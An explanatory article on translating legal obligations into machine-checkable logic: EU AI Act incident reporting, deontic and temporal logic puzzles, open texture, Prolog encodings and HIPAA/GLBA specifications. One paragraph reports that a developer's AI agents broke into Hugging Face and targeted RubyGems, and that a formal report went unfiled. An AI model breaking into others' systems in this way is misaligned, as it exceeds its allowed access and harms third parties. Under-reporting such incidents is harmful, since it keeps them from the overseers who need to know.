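# Turning legal obligations on AI into machine-checkable specifications, and what is lost

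## How a legal duty becomes a formula, and why open-textured words resist

A formal specification states a requirement in a language precise enough for software to decide whether given facts satisfy it. Engineers write them for railway signals, where a program must rule out two green lights for one stretch of track. The idea of doing the same for law goes back at least to 1957, when the American law professor Layman Allen proposed symbolic logic as a drafting tool. Encoding means translating a legal text into a formal specification. The encoder, a person or a program, produces formulas or code that a computer can use to check a record of events.

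The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has created a new use for translating legal duties into formulas. It places duties on companies whose systems may sort thousands of job applications or medical scans in a day. No compliance department can read all the resulting logs, but software can. However, legislators write for readers who will use judgment, and words like "serious" or "reasonable" don't come with a test that a program could apply. The Act's duty to report serious incidents is a useful example of both the method and its difficulties, because it combines several such words with a deadline in days.

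### From Article 73 to a formula

Encoding a legal duty takes six steps. The encoder chooses a provision, settles on an interpretation, defines predicates, writes the formula, connects it to records and runs the check.

Article 73 requires providers, the companies that put a high-risk AI system on the market, to report any serious incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. The text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, current to July 2026, sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer, becomes aware" of the incident. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a "widespread infringement" (roughly, an unlawful practice that harms people in several member states) or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

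Choosing which provisions to encode also takes some care, because Article 73 depends on other articles. Article 3 defines a serious incident and Chapter III sets the criteria for a high-risk system, so an encoder who copied Article 73 alone would have the right deadline but could not tell who must meet it. The Chapter III criteria also start later than the duty itself. Under the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and only the first three sections of Chapter III apply later. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

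The encoder must next decide whose awareness starts the clock. On one reading, the provider's 15 days start when a hospital notices that an error has seriously injured a patient, even if the hospital has not yet telephoned the provider. On the other, the hospital's knowledge counts only where the hospital itself has to report. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) mostly supports the second reading. It describes the 15 days as running from the provider's awareness, and it transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that cannot reach the provider. But on critical infrastructure, the same draft refers to the "provider/deployer" becoming aware.

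A predicate is a basic statement in a formula whose truth must come from outside the logic. Two are enough here: "aware", true at the moment the provider learns of an incident, and "report", true at the moment the authority receives the report. The formula is then

always (aware implies eventually within 15 days report)

The formula holds if, every time the record shows the provider becoming aware of an incident, a report follows within 15 days. It has to hold for each incident separately, because otherwise a single report would discharge the duty for every incident the provider had learned of in the previous 15 days.

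The encoder decides which entries in the company's records make the formula's predicates true. "Aware" might become the time an employee opened a ticket in the incident register. That time is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the software checks in place of the legal condition. A provider whose staff discuss an incident for a week before opening a ticket therefore gets an extra week to meet the deadline.

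Suppose a provider becomes aware of two incidents on Friday 3 March 2028 and of a third on 15 March, and the software checks the register on 22 March. The provider reported the first incident on 10 March, which satisfies the formula. It has not reported the third but still has time, so the formula is neither satisfied nor violated yet. It reported the second on Monday 20 March. Software that counts 15 times 24 hours will wrongly flag a violation, because the EU's general regulation on time limits, from 1971, leaves out the day of the event and moves a deadline that falls on a Saturday to the end of the next working day. A machine therefore needs a second legal text to count even "15 days", the most formula-like phrase in the article.

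### Operators for duty and for time

Deontic logic adds operators for what ought to be to ordinary logic, which deals with what is the case. It took its modern form in a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. O(p) means that p is obligatory, P(p) that it is permitted and F(p) that it is forbidden. Any one of these operators can define the other two. For example, F(p) is equivalent to O(not p), and P(p) means that there is no obligation to refrain from p. O(p) does not imply p, so "the provider must report" and "the provider did not report" can both be true, in which case the provider has violated the obligation.

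Article 73 uses all three. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to report, which is O(report). Paragraph 5 allows it to send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which is P(incomplete report). Paragraph 6 forbids it to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is F(alter), but this prohibition ends once the provider has informed the authorities.

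Temporal logic handles that last qualification. "Always p" means that p holds at every moment from now on, and "eventually p" means that p holds now or at some later moment. "p until q" means that q will happen and p holds up to then. "p since q" means that q happened and p has held ever since. Metric versions add time bounds to each operator. The backward-looking form, "since", often suits programs that monitor a live log, because it needs only events that have already happened. An incident report is overdue when "no report since aware" is true and awareness began more than 15 days ago.

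Small choices among these operators change who is in breach. Read strictly, "not alter until inform" requires the provider to inform the authorities at some point, so a provider that never altered the system would still violate it by not reporting. The prohibition on altering doesn't impose that duty, which comes from elsewhere in the article, so the encoder needs a weaker "until" that allows the provider never to report as long as nobody alters the system. Without a time bound, "eventually report" could never fail on a finite record, because the report might still come later.

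Legislators also sometimes specify only one end of a time interval. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, Borges and colleagues, 2018) examines the EU regulation on driving and rest times for truck and bus drivers, which computers enforce from tachograph data. A driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week after it, but the regulation sets no earliest date. Read literally, it would let a driver count extra rest taken three years earlier.

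The 15-day formula does not use the obligation operator O. It treats the duty as a pattern that a log either has or lacks. That is enough for monitoring, which means detecting violations in a record of events. In enforcement, software prevents violations by blocking or causing events. Here, it might send the report automatically before the deadline. Deontic operators such as O are needed to reason about duties themselves, for instance about contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only when someone has already broken another duty.

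### Exceptions, and the trouble with "unless"

Paragraphs 3 and 4 of Article 73, which set the two-day and ten-day limits, both open with "Notwithstanding paragraph 2". An encoder can still add them to the general rule rather than treat them as exceptions, since whoever reports within two days has also reported within fifteen. Paragraph 10 does need to be treated as an exception, because where the AI system is a medical device, the provider need notify only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Suppose someone enters into a program that a high-risk system has seriously injured a patient, and the program concludes that the provider must report under Article 73. If they then enter that the system is a medical device, the program has to withdraw that conclusion.

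As Grimmelmann (2022) explains in *Programming Languages and Law*, classical logic is monotonic: once a conclusion follows from some premises, no further premise can remove it. Many legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning that they hold on present knowledge but fail if an exception turns up. A defeasible rule allows for this because its conclusion stands unless an exception or a stronger rule applies. Some researchers have designed programming languages around such rules. Catala lets the programmer attach exceptions to a statutory definition much as the drafter did, and PROLEG gives a conclusion a default value when there is no evidence, which suits questions about the burden of proof.

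Reading "A, unless B" simply as "if not B, then A" causes two problems. Jespersen and colleagues point out that in classical logic this is equivalent to "if not A, then B", so A and B can change places. "The provider must report, unless the system is a medical device" would then mean the same as "the system is a medical device, unless the provider must report", which makes a fact about the product depend on a duty. The simple reading also leaves open what happens when B is true, whereas a drafter who writes "unless" usually means that the duty does not apply in that case.

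Legal outcomes also often depend more on what someone has shown than on what is true. In an example that Jespersen and colleagues take from earlier work, two crimes each carry two years in prison, and a person has certainly committed one or the other. In classical logic, it follows that the person goes to prison for two years, but a court cannot impose that sentence because nobody has proved either crime.

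### What the formula leaves unsettled

The 15-day formula is exact, but it covers less than half of the sentence it comes from. Article 73 requires the provider to report "immediately" once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and 15 days is only the outer limit. A provider that traces a patient's injury to its software on day 2 and reports on day 14 breaks the law even though it satisfies the formula. Compliance software that shows green until day 15 in effect extends the provider's deadline.

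An encoder could add a second formula for "immediately", but it would need a specific time limit. The draft guidance gives deployers 24 hours to inform the provider, but it gives no figure for providers reporting to the authorities. The encoder could apply the 24-hour limit to providers too, but that would be solely the encoder's decision.

"Reasonable likelihood" is harder to formalize. The draft guidance tests causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred without the malfunction. It also counts indirect causes, as when a physician relies on a system's misreading of a scan and the patient is harmed. Logs don't record what would have happened without the malfunction. The test also works poorly when several systems interact. If two products from different companies would each have been enough to cause the harm, removing either one changes nothing, so neither counts as a cause under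 the test. A submission to the Commission's consultation, described in Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents*, called the draft's one-to-one view of causation a loophole.

"Becomes aware" raises the question of whose knowledge counts as the company's. An engineer may have seen an odd error rate, or monitoring software may have sent an alert that nobody opened.

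The remaining term is "serious". The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the outcomes that make an incident serious, but the list itself uses the word three times: serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. The draft guidance turns some of this into facts a program could look up. An injury that requires a stay in hospital can count as serious harm to health. Damage to property must exceed 5% of the purchase price and also leave the property unusable for its purpose. Elsewhere the guidance explains "serious" with another open-textured word, as when it treats a psychological disease as serious if it impairs "significant life activities".

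The draft goes further on fundamental rights, where it narrows the statute. Article 3 covers any infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect those rights, and does not use the word "serious". Under the European Commission's draft, providers would report only infringements that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. If a system rejected a single job applicant because of her ethnicity, an encoding based on the Act alone and one based on the draft would give opposite answers about whether the provider must report it.

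The word "serious" has already caused a dispute, though under a separate duty that the Act places on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It later discovered that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, but filed no formal report about this. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026) observed that the law is not entirely clear on how grave an incident must be, and that the company may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the Hugging Face case was reportable and that future incidents may not be. Software with a predicate called "serious" would not have settled the dispute, which is about when to set that predicate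 to true. A predicate that a person must decide because software cannot is called a subjective predicate.

### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 essay *Verifiability*. He asked whether we would still call a creature a cat if it looked and behaved like one but then grew gigantic, or came back to life after dying. Our rules for using the word don't settle this, because nobody who used it had such a case in mind. Waismann claimed that nearly all words for things in the world are like this. We can tighten a definition to cover every case we think of, but it may still not settle one we didn't foresee.

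H. L. A. Hart brought the point into law, first in a 1958 article and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule forbidding vehicles in the park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of doubtful cases, in which officials have to choose. He thought the penumbra unavoidable because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully decided what they want. For example, no one has weighed children's pleasure against quiet in the park until someone brings an electric toy car there.

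Hart's picture is fairly encouraging for an encoder, who can encode the core and send the penumbra to a person. But Lon Fuller replied, also in 1958, that we understand even the easy cases through the rule's purpose. In one of his examples, local patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is doubtful that the rule against vehicles forbids it. Another example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man has nodded off sitting upright at three in the morning, waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Most people would say the rule is meant for the second man, even though only the first is asleep.

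Frederick Schauer, a later defender of rules, answered that we see a problem with the truck only because the word "vehicle" does cover it. In his view, words have a meaning of their own, and the real question is whether officials should follow it when the result looks foolish. I think Schauer is right about language, but the encoder's difficulty remains. A machine checking a formal specification always applies the words as encoded, even when the result is foolish, unless somebody has given it a way to stop and refer the case to a person.

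A rule's purpose can also support conflicting readings. The draft guidance says that Article 73 should work as an early warning system, which favours a broad reading of "serious", since small incidents often come before large ones. But it describes the limit to serious incidents as a filter that spares authorities reports they cannot act on, which favours a narrow reading.

Open texture is easily confused with other obstacles to encoding, which have different remedies. An ambiguous phrase, for example, has two or more definite meanings, and the encoder can choose one. The driving-time regulation defines a week as running from Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00, but in places "week" must also mean any 168 consecutive hours. A rest taken from 23:30 every Sunday to 00:30 on Monday is weekly in the second sense, but in the first it is unclear which week it belongs to. Jespersen and colleagues object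 that in such cases the programmers decide what the law is.

Vagueness concerns degree. Harm, for example, ranges from slight to serious with no natural boundary. A threshold such as 5% of the purchase price removes the doubt but makes some results near the line arbitrary. Thresholds don't remove open texture, because it concerns cases that nobody has imagined yet. Legislators also sometimes leave a matter open on purpose. Article 73 requires the authority to take "appropriate measures" within seven days of a report. Software can check whether the authority met the deadline and record which official chose the measures, but an encoding that also fixed the measures would remove discretion that the law grants. Grimmelmann mentions a language, s(LAW), that handles ambiguity and discretion by producing one answer for each way of resolving the doubt.

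### Rules and standards

Legislators can decide how much of a law to leave open. They can write a rule, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, or a standard, such as "drive safely", which leaves judgment to whoever applies it. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by whether lawmakers determine the law's content before people act or courts determine it afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to make, but a standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will say, and every court has to work it out. The extra work of making a rule is worthwhile when the same situation comes up thousands of times, but when situations are rare and varied, it takes less work to let courts decide cases as they arise.

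Kaplow argued that a rule can be as detailed as its makers have the resources to make it, so the common complaint that rules are crude applies only to simple ones. A simple speed limit, for example, catches the careful driver on an empty road and misses the reckless one in fog. An encoder can add a condition for fog because fog is a known hazard, but cannot add one for a case nobody has foreseen, such as Waismann's gigantic cat.

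Article 73 uses a rule to set the last permissible day and standards for nearly everything that determines whether the time limit is running. Encoding a standard turns it into a rule, so the encoder makes the decision before the event instead of a court making it afterwards. Grimmelmann expects formal languages to work best where texts already use rules, where the people involved value clarity highly, and where the same structures recur. He names contracts, wills and parts of property law.

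### The British Nationality Act as a program

The best-known early encoding took a statute that seemed to meet those conditions. The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen, and Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), chose it because much statutory law consists, like this Act, of definitions. They wrote it in Prolog, a programming language whose programs are lists of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions". In simplified form, the Act's first rule reads:

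x is a British citizen if x's place of birth is the United Kingdom, and x's date of birth is after the Act's commencement, and at that date a parent of x is a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

Given facts about a person, the program works backwards from the conclusion, looks for a rule that would yield it, and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in turn. When a condition includes the word "settled", the program applies the definition given elsewhere in the Act.

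The program treats as false whatever it cannot prove, an assumption known as negation as failure. This lets Prolog withdraw conclusions, which its pure logical core cannot do. It works very well for the Act's presumption that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Without proof of the contrary, the program concludes that the child is a citizen, and it withdraws that conclusion if the mother turns up with foreign papers. For an adult whose parents' documents are missing, the same assumption yields "not a citizen", where an official might ask for more evidence. According to a summary by COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, Sergot and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that legislation often lists all the cases in which a predicate holds. The program asked its user whether vague conditions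 such as "good character" were met.

Philip Leith, a researcher in Northern Ireland who had moved from computing to law, published his attack the same year as *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The project assumed that a statute consists of clear rules, which a programmer can copy, and a few vague terms, which can be set aside. Leith denied that any legal rule is clear before someone has interpreted it. In his view, courts and officials make the text clear by applying it, and a programmer who finds a section clear has interpreted it without noticing. The Act was a good target because it had come into force only in 1983 and hardly any court had ruled on it. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith recalls that Prolog was then the de facto standard for such work in Britain and had government funding, and that the dispute reached *The Guardian*.

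Defenders of the program replied that they had set out to show that existing techniques could handle a statute of realistic size, not to replace judges, and that they had left the vague terms to people. Another reply is that public officials must settle on an interpretation in advance whether or not anyone translates the law into logic. According to Grimmelmann, the French tax authority has to turn about 3,500 pages of tax code into an amount due for each taxpayer, and uses a programming language it designed for the purpose in 1990. With millions of returns to process, it cannot wait for a court to clarify every rule. A formula that follows the statute section by section at least lets a lawyer find the interpretation and dispute it.

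These replies concede much of Leith's point, that someone has to interpret the law before anyone can encode it, and claim only that the encoding is useful afterwards. His objection then applies most strongly to encodings that hide the second of the six steps. A reader who sees "always (aware implies eventually within 15 days report)" cannot tell that the encoder chose between the hospital's awareness and the provider's unless the encoder wrote the choice down.

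## The EU AI Act written in deontic logic

A reporting deadline can be formalized without the obligation operator O. This is harder for a law that also says what people must do after breaking it, and the AI Act contains many such contrary-to-duty obligations. In a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (2025), Lawniczak tried to encode some of them. Lawniczak and Benzmüller, one of the thesis supervisors, followed it with a conference paper, *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025). The thesis uses the European Commission's 2021 draft and the paper uses the final text, so their article numbers and some of the duties differ.

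Both used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs, with two tools. Sledgehammer looks for a proof that a conclusion follows from the premises. Nitpick looks for a model, which assigns true or false to every predicate so that all the premises are true. If it finds one, the premises are consistent. If it finds one in which a proposed conclusion is false, the conclusion doesn't follow.

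### What the text demands of a logic

Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the Act several times and sorted its sentences by the kind of logic each seems to need. The examples below come from the final text.

| Feature | Example | Logic proposed | Encoded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations, prohibitions, permissions | Article 8: high-risk systems "shall comply" with the requirements | Standard deontic logic | Yes |
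| Contrary-to-duty obligations | Article 20: providers must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform | Dyadic deontic logic | Yes |
| Duties of particular actors | Article 16: providers must have a quality management system | Logics of agency | In part |
| Beliefs | Article 20: the duty starts when providers "have reason to consider" that a system does not conform | Epistemic logic | No |
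| Time | Article 23: importers must check a system before placing it on the market | Temporal logic | No |
| Exceptions | Article 5: police may not use live remote biometric identification in public unless "strictly necessary" for listed aims | Non-monotonic logic | By a workaround |
| Matters of degree | Article 7: "the extent to which" | Fuzzy logic | No |

Leaving some features out of the encoding also affects the features it includes. Article 20 appears twice in the table because the provider's duty to correct a system depends on a belief that the system does not comply. If nobody could have noticed a defect, the provider has no duty to correct it yet. If the encoder replaces the belief with "the system does not comply", the duty starts at once, and the provider may be in breach before it has any reason to look for a defect.

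Lawniczak wrote two separate rules to handle exceptions. If the police use live biometric identification for a targeted search when it is not strictly necessary, the system ought to be prohibited. If it is strictly necessary, the system counts as high-risk. Sledgehammer and Nitpick handled both cases correctly. But when nobody has entered whether the use is strictly necessary, neither rule applies and the software draws no conclusion. A defeasible rule would keep the ban in place until someone showed that the exception held.

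The thesis encodes Article 5's statement that certain practices "shall be prohibited" as O(prohibited), meaning that the system ought to be prohibited. This reads like an instruction to a legislature, but the Act itself imposes the ban. The formula also does not imply that a company using such a system has broken a duty. According to a footnote in the paper, "shall" sometimes creates a legal fact instead of stating a duty, but its primary use is to state duties.

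Fuzzy logic gives a statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Lawniczak and Benzmüller propose it for phrases such as "strictly necessary" but leave the work for later. It may not help much. Somebody would have to decide that a search was necessary to degree 0.7 and then decide whether 0.7 was enough, because the police either may use the system or may not. One of their examples, "at a minimum" in Article 11, introduces a list of things that the technical documentation must contain, so it isn't a matter of degree.

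### How a broken duty produces a contradiction

Standard deontic logic interprets O(p) with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. O(p) is true when p is true in every ideal world, that is, in every world where things are as they ought to be. Three principles follow from this picture or are built into it:

- K: if O(p implies q), then O(p) implies O(q).
- D: if O(p), then not O(not p). Duties never conflict.
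- Necessitation: if logic alone guarantees p, then O(p).

The thesis tests this logic on Article 16 of the 2021 draft, which told providers to make sure that their high-risk systems complied and to inform the national authorities of any non-compliance. (The final Act is narrower. Under Article 20, a provider informs its distributors and certain others, and informs the authorities if the system presents a risk.) Let c mean "the system complies" and r mean "the authorities receive a report of non-compliance". For one particular high-risk system, the premises are:

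1. O(c). The system ought to comply.
2. not c implies O(r). If it does not comply, the authorities ought to receive a report.
3. O(c implies not r). It ought to be that the authorities receive no report about a compliant system.
4. not c. This system does not comply.

Four steps lead to a contradiction:

5. O(r), from 2 and 4.
6. O(c) implies O(not r), from 3 by K.
7. O(not r), from 1 and 6.
8. not O(not r), from 5 by D.

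Lines 7 and 8 cannot both be true. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the puzzle in 1963, using four sentences about a man. The man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These sentences seem compatible and none seems to repeat another, but in standard deontic logic they lead to the same contradiction.

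In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Lawniczak demonstrated this by adding a predicate called "kill_everyone", which no premise mentions. Sledgehammer proved that the authorities ought to receive a report, that they ought not to, and that the AI system ought to kill everyone. Compliance software built on these premises would therefore confirm any duty a user asked about.

The position of "ought" changes what can be proved. When the paper states such premises in English, it puts "It ought to be that" in front of the second and not the third, the reverse of the code. Read literally, the English gives O(not c implies r) and "c implies O(not r)". These imply neither a contradiction nor a duty to report. O(not c implies r) already follows from O(c), because in a world where the system complies, "if it does not comply, then r" is true whatever r is. The English version of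 premise 2 therefore adds nothing to premise 1, whereas the code's version helps to prove every statement.

### The premise that the encoder supplied

Premise 3 is not in the Act. Lawniczak says the draft does not state it explicitly but a reader can infer it. The reason given in a code comment is that reporting a compliant system for non-compliance "would make no sense".

Without premise 3, the contradiction disappears, as an example with two worlds shows. In the actual world, the system does not comply. In the only ideal world, it complies and the authorities receive a report anyway. Premises 1, 2 and 4 are then all true.

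This ideal is strange, though, because the draft used the word "inform", and nobody can inform an authority of non-compliance that does not exist. If r has that meaning, "r implies not c" is true by definition in every world. Necessitation turns it into O(r implies not c), which is logically equivalent to premise 3, so the contradiction returns even without that invented duty. Removing premise 3 avoids the contradiction only if r is just a label, without the ordinary meaning of "inform".

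Two better readings avoid the problem. In a footnote to the paper, Lawniczak and Benzmüller thank an unnamed commentator for one of them, which is that "must not" should perhaps be "need not". Premise 3 would then mean that if the system complies, there is no duty to report. This reading has no consequences for a system that does not comply, and it is closer to the law. In the paper's own example, the third premise forbids the provider of a compliant system to take any corrective action, and the Act contains no such ban.

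The other reading brings in time. A provider that discovers in May that its system has been non-compliant since March cannot undo the earlier non-compliance. It ought now to repair the system and report the breach, and it can do both. But the experiments left out time, among other features.

### Duties that depend on the situation

The usual remedy is to change the logic. The dyadic deontic logic of José Carmo and Andrew Jones, first published in 2002, has a two-place operator. O(r | not c) means that r ought to be the case when c is false. A context is a set of worlds, and a function assigns to each context the propositions that are obligatory there. Chisholm's puzzle becomes O(c | anything), O(r | not c), O(not r | c) and not c. The duty not to report now belongs to the context in which the system complies, and no rule carries it over to a context in which the system doesn't.

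Carmo and Jones also separate ideal from actual duties. Each world has a set of alternatives that are still open and a larger set that also includes those that were once open. If the system's non-compliance was once avoidable but is now settled, the provider had an ideal duty to comply and has an actual duty to report. Each duty must be possible to violate, so at least one of the relevant alternatives must be a world where it is not fulfilled.

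Lawniczak reran the Article 16 example in this logic. Nitpick found a model, so the premises were consistent. Sledgehammer proved that the duty to report follows from them. Nitpick found counterexamples for the duty not to report and the duty to kill everyone, so neither follows. Lawniczak and Benzmüller conclude that the logic could represent selected contrary-to-duty obligations from the Act "without problems".

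The files in the thesis give reason to doubt this. Lawniczak kept the formulas from standard deontic logic, without using the conditional operator for premise 2, and only changed the definition of O, so that O(r) now meant O(r | anything). Premises 2 and 4 therefore still give an unconditional duty to report, and no possible world satisfies that duty, the duty to comply and premise 3 together. The new logic accepts this conflict because it merges duties only when some world fulfils them together.

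The model Nitpick printed has two worlds. In one, the system complies and there is no report. In the other, it does not comply and there is a report. The model lists both worlds as obligatory, so in this model the authorities both ought and ought not to receive a report, and the system both ought and ought not to comply. Lawniczak acknowledges that the thesis did not examine Nitpick's models in detail.

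Nor is this an accident of one model. The thesis lists the conditions that the function from contexts to duties must meet, and together they have a drastic consequence:

- Take any duty p, a world u where p is false and a world v where p is true. One condition lets the duty carry over to the smaller context that contains only u and v, where fulfilling it means being in v.
- Another condition extends this duty back to the context of all worlds, where it becomes a duty to avoid u.
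- Every world violates at least one of the three duties in the example, so there is a duty to avoid each world.
- To make any possible proposition obligatory, combine the duties to avoid all the worlds where it is false.

Everything possible is then obligatory, so if the system kills everyone in some world, it ought to kill everyone. Nitpick could find a counterexample to this obligation only in a model with no world where the system kills everyone.

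Using the conditional operator would not have been enough under the same conditions, because once somebody has broken one duty, everything still possible becomes obligatory. The mathematician Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen pointed out in 2017 that the conditions conflict, and Carmo and Jones published a revised logic in 2022. The thesis cites the revision but uses the earlier conditions. This flaw doesn't refute the idea of tying duties to contexts, but the experiment doesn't show that the idea works for the AI Act.

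### Saying who has the duty

In the example so far, a report ought to arrive, but nobody is specified as the sender. The Act nearly always names the responsible party, such as a provider, an importer or a national authority. Logics of agency add an operator called STIT, for "a sees to it that p", which lets someone encoding the Act write that the provider ought to see to it that the authorities receive a report.

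Lawniczak first tried a published logic that combines agency, duty and time. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and Nitpick refuted none, but Nitpick could not find a model of the logic as a whole. Nitpick can only handle finite models, and Lawniczak suspected that all models of this logic are infinite. This is correct. In this logic, no world lies in its own future, and every world has a later one. If one world is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, the first is also later than the third. With finitely many worlds, a sequence of later worlds would eventually return to one it had already passed, and that world would lie in its own future. When Lawniczak relaxed the condition that no world lies in its own future, Nitpick found a model, but it also found counterexamples to four principles that the logic is supposed to obey.

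The thesis then extended the Carmo and Jones logic in two ways, both using a minimal STIT operator that guarantees only that p is true if someone sees to it that p. The first extension gives each type of actor its own duties. Nitpick found models with up to two worlds before it ran out of time. This extension can express what providers must do, but not what the provider of a particular system must do. It also treats the types as separate, although the Act sometimes treats a distributor or importer as a provider.

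The second version attaches duties to individual actors and describes them with predicates, which suits the Act much better. For this version, Nitpick found a model with one world but none with two. A one-world model can't represent a breach, which requires both the actual world, where nobody fulfils the duty, and another world where somebody does. When Lawniczak added the Article 16 example to this version, Nitpick timed out. Both versions also copy the conditions that make everything that is possible obligatory.

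### What a proof of consistency covers

Finding a model is still worthwhile because it shows that the premises do not contradict each other, and software working from contradictory premises is useless. But the model with the two conflicting worlds also passed this test, so consistency is weak evidence that the formulas resemble the law.

These checks don't test whether any AI system meets the Act's requirements. In the thesis, a single predicate, "compliance_req_chap2", stands for a whole chapter of requirements, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Nitpick simply makes it true in some worlds and false in others, and Sledgehammer would find the same proofs if the predicate had an unrelated name throughout. Someone has to decide when the predicate is true, for instance with the questionnaires used by the tools that *An Empirical Study and Assessment of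 EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) examines.

Parts of the law that the chosen logic cannot express also tend to end up inside predicates. Article 32 of the draft gave the Commission and other member states one month to object when a national authority approved a body to assess AI systems. Lawniczak encoded the whole article, with four kinds of actor, and Sledgehammer proved all five conclusions that should follow. But the one-month limit appears only in the name of a predicate, which stands for an objection raised within that period. The software cannot calculate whether an objection met the deadline, so a person has to enter that as a fact.

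Lawniczak also notes that a lay reader analyzed the Act and that a legal expert should check the analysis. This check matters most for steps such as premise 3, where the encoder added something that is not in the text.

### Vocabularies instead of proofs

Other researchers have had more modest aims in making the Act machine-readable. Some have built ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of classes, such as "provider" or "risk", and the relations between them. In *DAOnt*, Leyva-Sánchez, Linde and colleagues (2025) mention three for the AI Act: AIRO (2022) for the risks of AI systems, VAIR (2023) for risk assessments, and TAIR (2024) for clauses of the Act and related ISO standards. AIRO and VAIR appeared before the Act's final text. The rules themselves can be written in LegalRuleML, a markup language that can record obligations, exceptions and dates, but Leyva-Sánchez and colleagues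 find that few people use it outside specialised reasoning systems.

Their own ontology covers a related law, the EU's Data Act. It models the law's main concepts but turns only three provisions, out of 50 articles, into checks. In one test, a man asks the manufacturer of his smartwatch for the health data it has collected, and the manufacturer does nothing. A query over the recorded facts finds a request with no matching delivery and reports a violation of Article 4(1). The query avoids Chisholm's puzzle because it looks for a missing event and does not reason about what anyone ought to do next. The article also requires the manufacturer to hand over the data "without undue delay", securely and in a usable format, but the ontology only identifies companies that failed to provide the data.

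## American health and bank privacy law in temporal logic

The most extensive encodings of American privacy law define which sequences of events are lawful, without using an operator for obligation. Software then compares an organisation's records with that definition. The encodings cover parts of two laws. The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, limits what hospitals, doctors and health insurers may do with patients' data. GLBA, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, sets limits for banks and other financial institutions.

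### Contextual integrity as a logic

The work started from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. She argued in 2004 that privacy is a right to the appropriate flow of personal information, and that what is appropriate depends on the context. For example, a doctor may pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer. The norms of a context depend on the roles of the sender, the recipient and the person concerned, on the type of information, and on terms such as consent or confidentiality.

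In 2006 Adam Barth, Anupam Datta, John Mitchell and Nissenbaum expressed contextual integrity, Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in temporal logic. Datta, Blocki and colleagues describe the logic's two kinds of norm in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. A positive norm permits a transmission if some condition holds, as when HIPAA lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm permits a transmission only if some condition holds, as when HIPAA requires the patient's authorization before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes. A transmission is lawful if it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm. A therapist who sends psychotherapy notes to another clinic for treatment without the patient's authorization therefore breaks the law, because the transmission satisfies the positive norm but violates the negative one.

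Barth and colleagues encoded only five clauses of HIPAA and four of GLBA. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, set out to encode every clause on transmitting information, and found the 2006 logic too weak. It ignored the purpose of a disclosure. It knew the order of events but not the time between them, so it could not express "within 30 days". It also could not handle a clause that refers to itself. Their extended logic, PrivacyLFP, adds all of this. Its main formula is

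always (p sends m to r implies maysend(p, r, m))

where "maysend" stands for "at least one positive norm holds and all negative norms hold".

DeYoung and colleagues write exceptions into the norms. An exception to a negative norm becomes an alternative, joined by "or". An exception to a positive norm becomes a further condition, joined by "and". For example, a hospital may report domestic violence, and it must inform the victim of the report. The software therefore never has to withdraw a conclusion, which it would have to do with defeasible rules. But whoever encodes the law has to find every exception beforehand and rewrite the norm whenever the legislature adds one.

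### What the encoding covers

The encoding covers seven sections of HIPAA's Privacy Rule (502, 506, 508, 510, 512, 514 and 524 in Part 164 of the federal regulations) and two of GLBA (6802 and 6803). The HIPAA part has 84 clauses: 58 positive norms, 7 negative norms and 19 exceptions. The GLBA part has 5 negative norms, 10 exceptions and no positive norms. HIPAA forbids any disclosure that no clause permits, so if the person encoding it overlooks a norm, the result will tend to be false alarms. GLBA allows disclosures by default, so an overlooked norm will tend to lead to missed violations.

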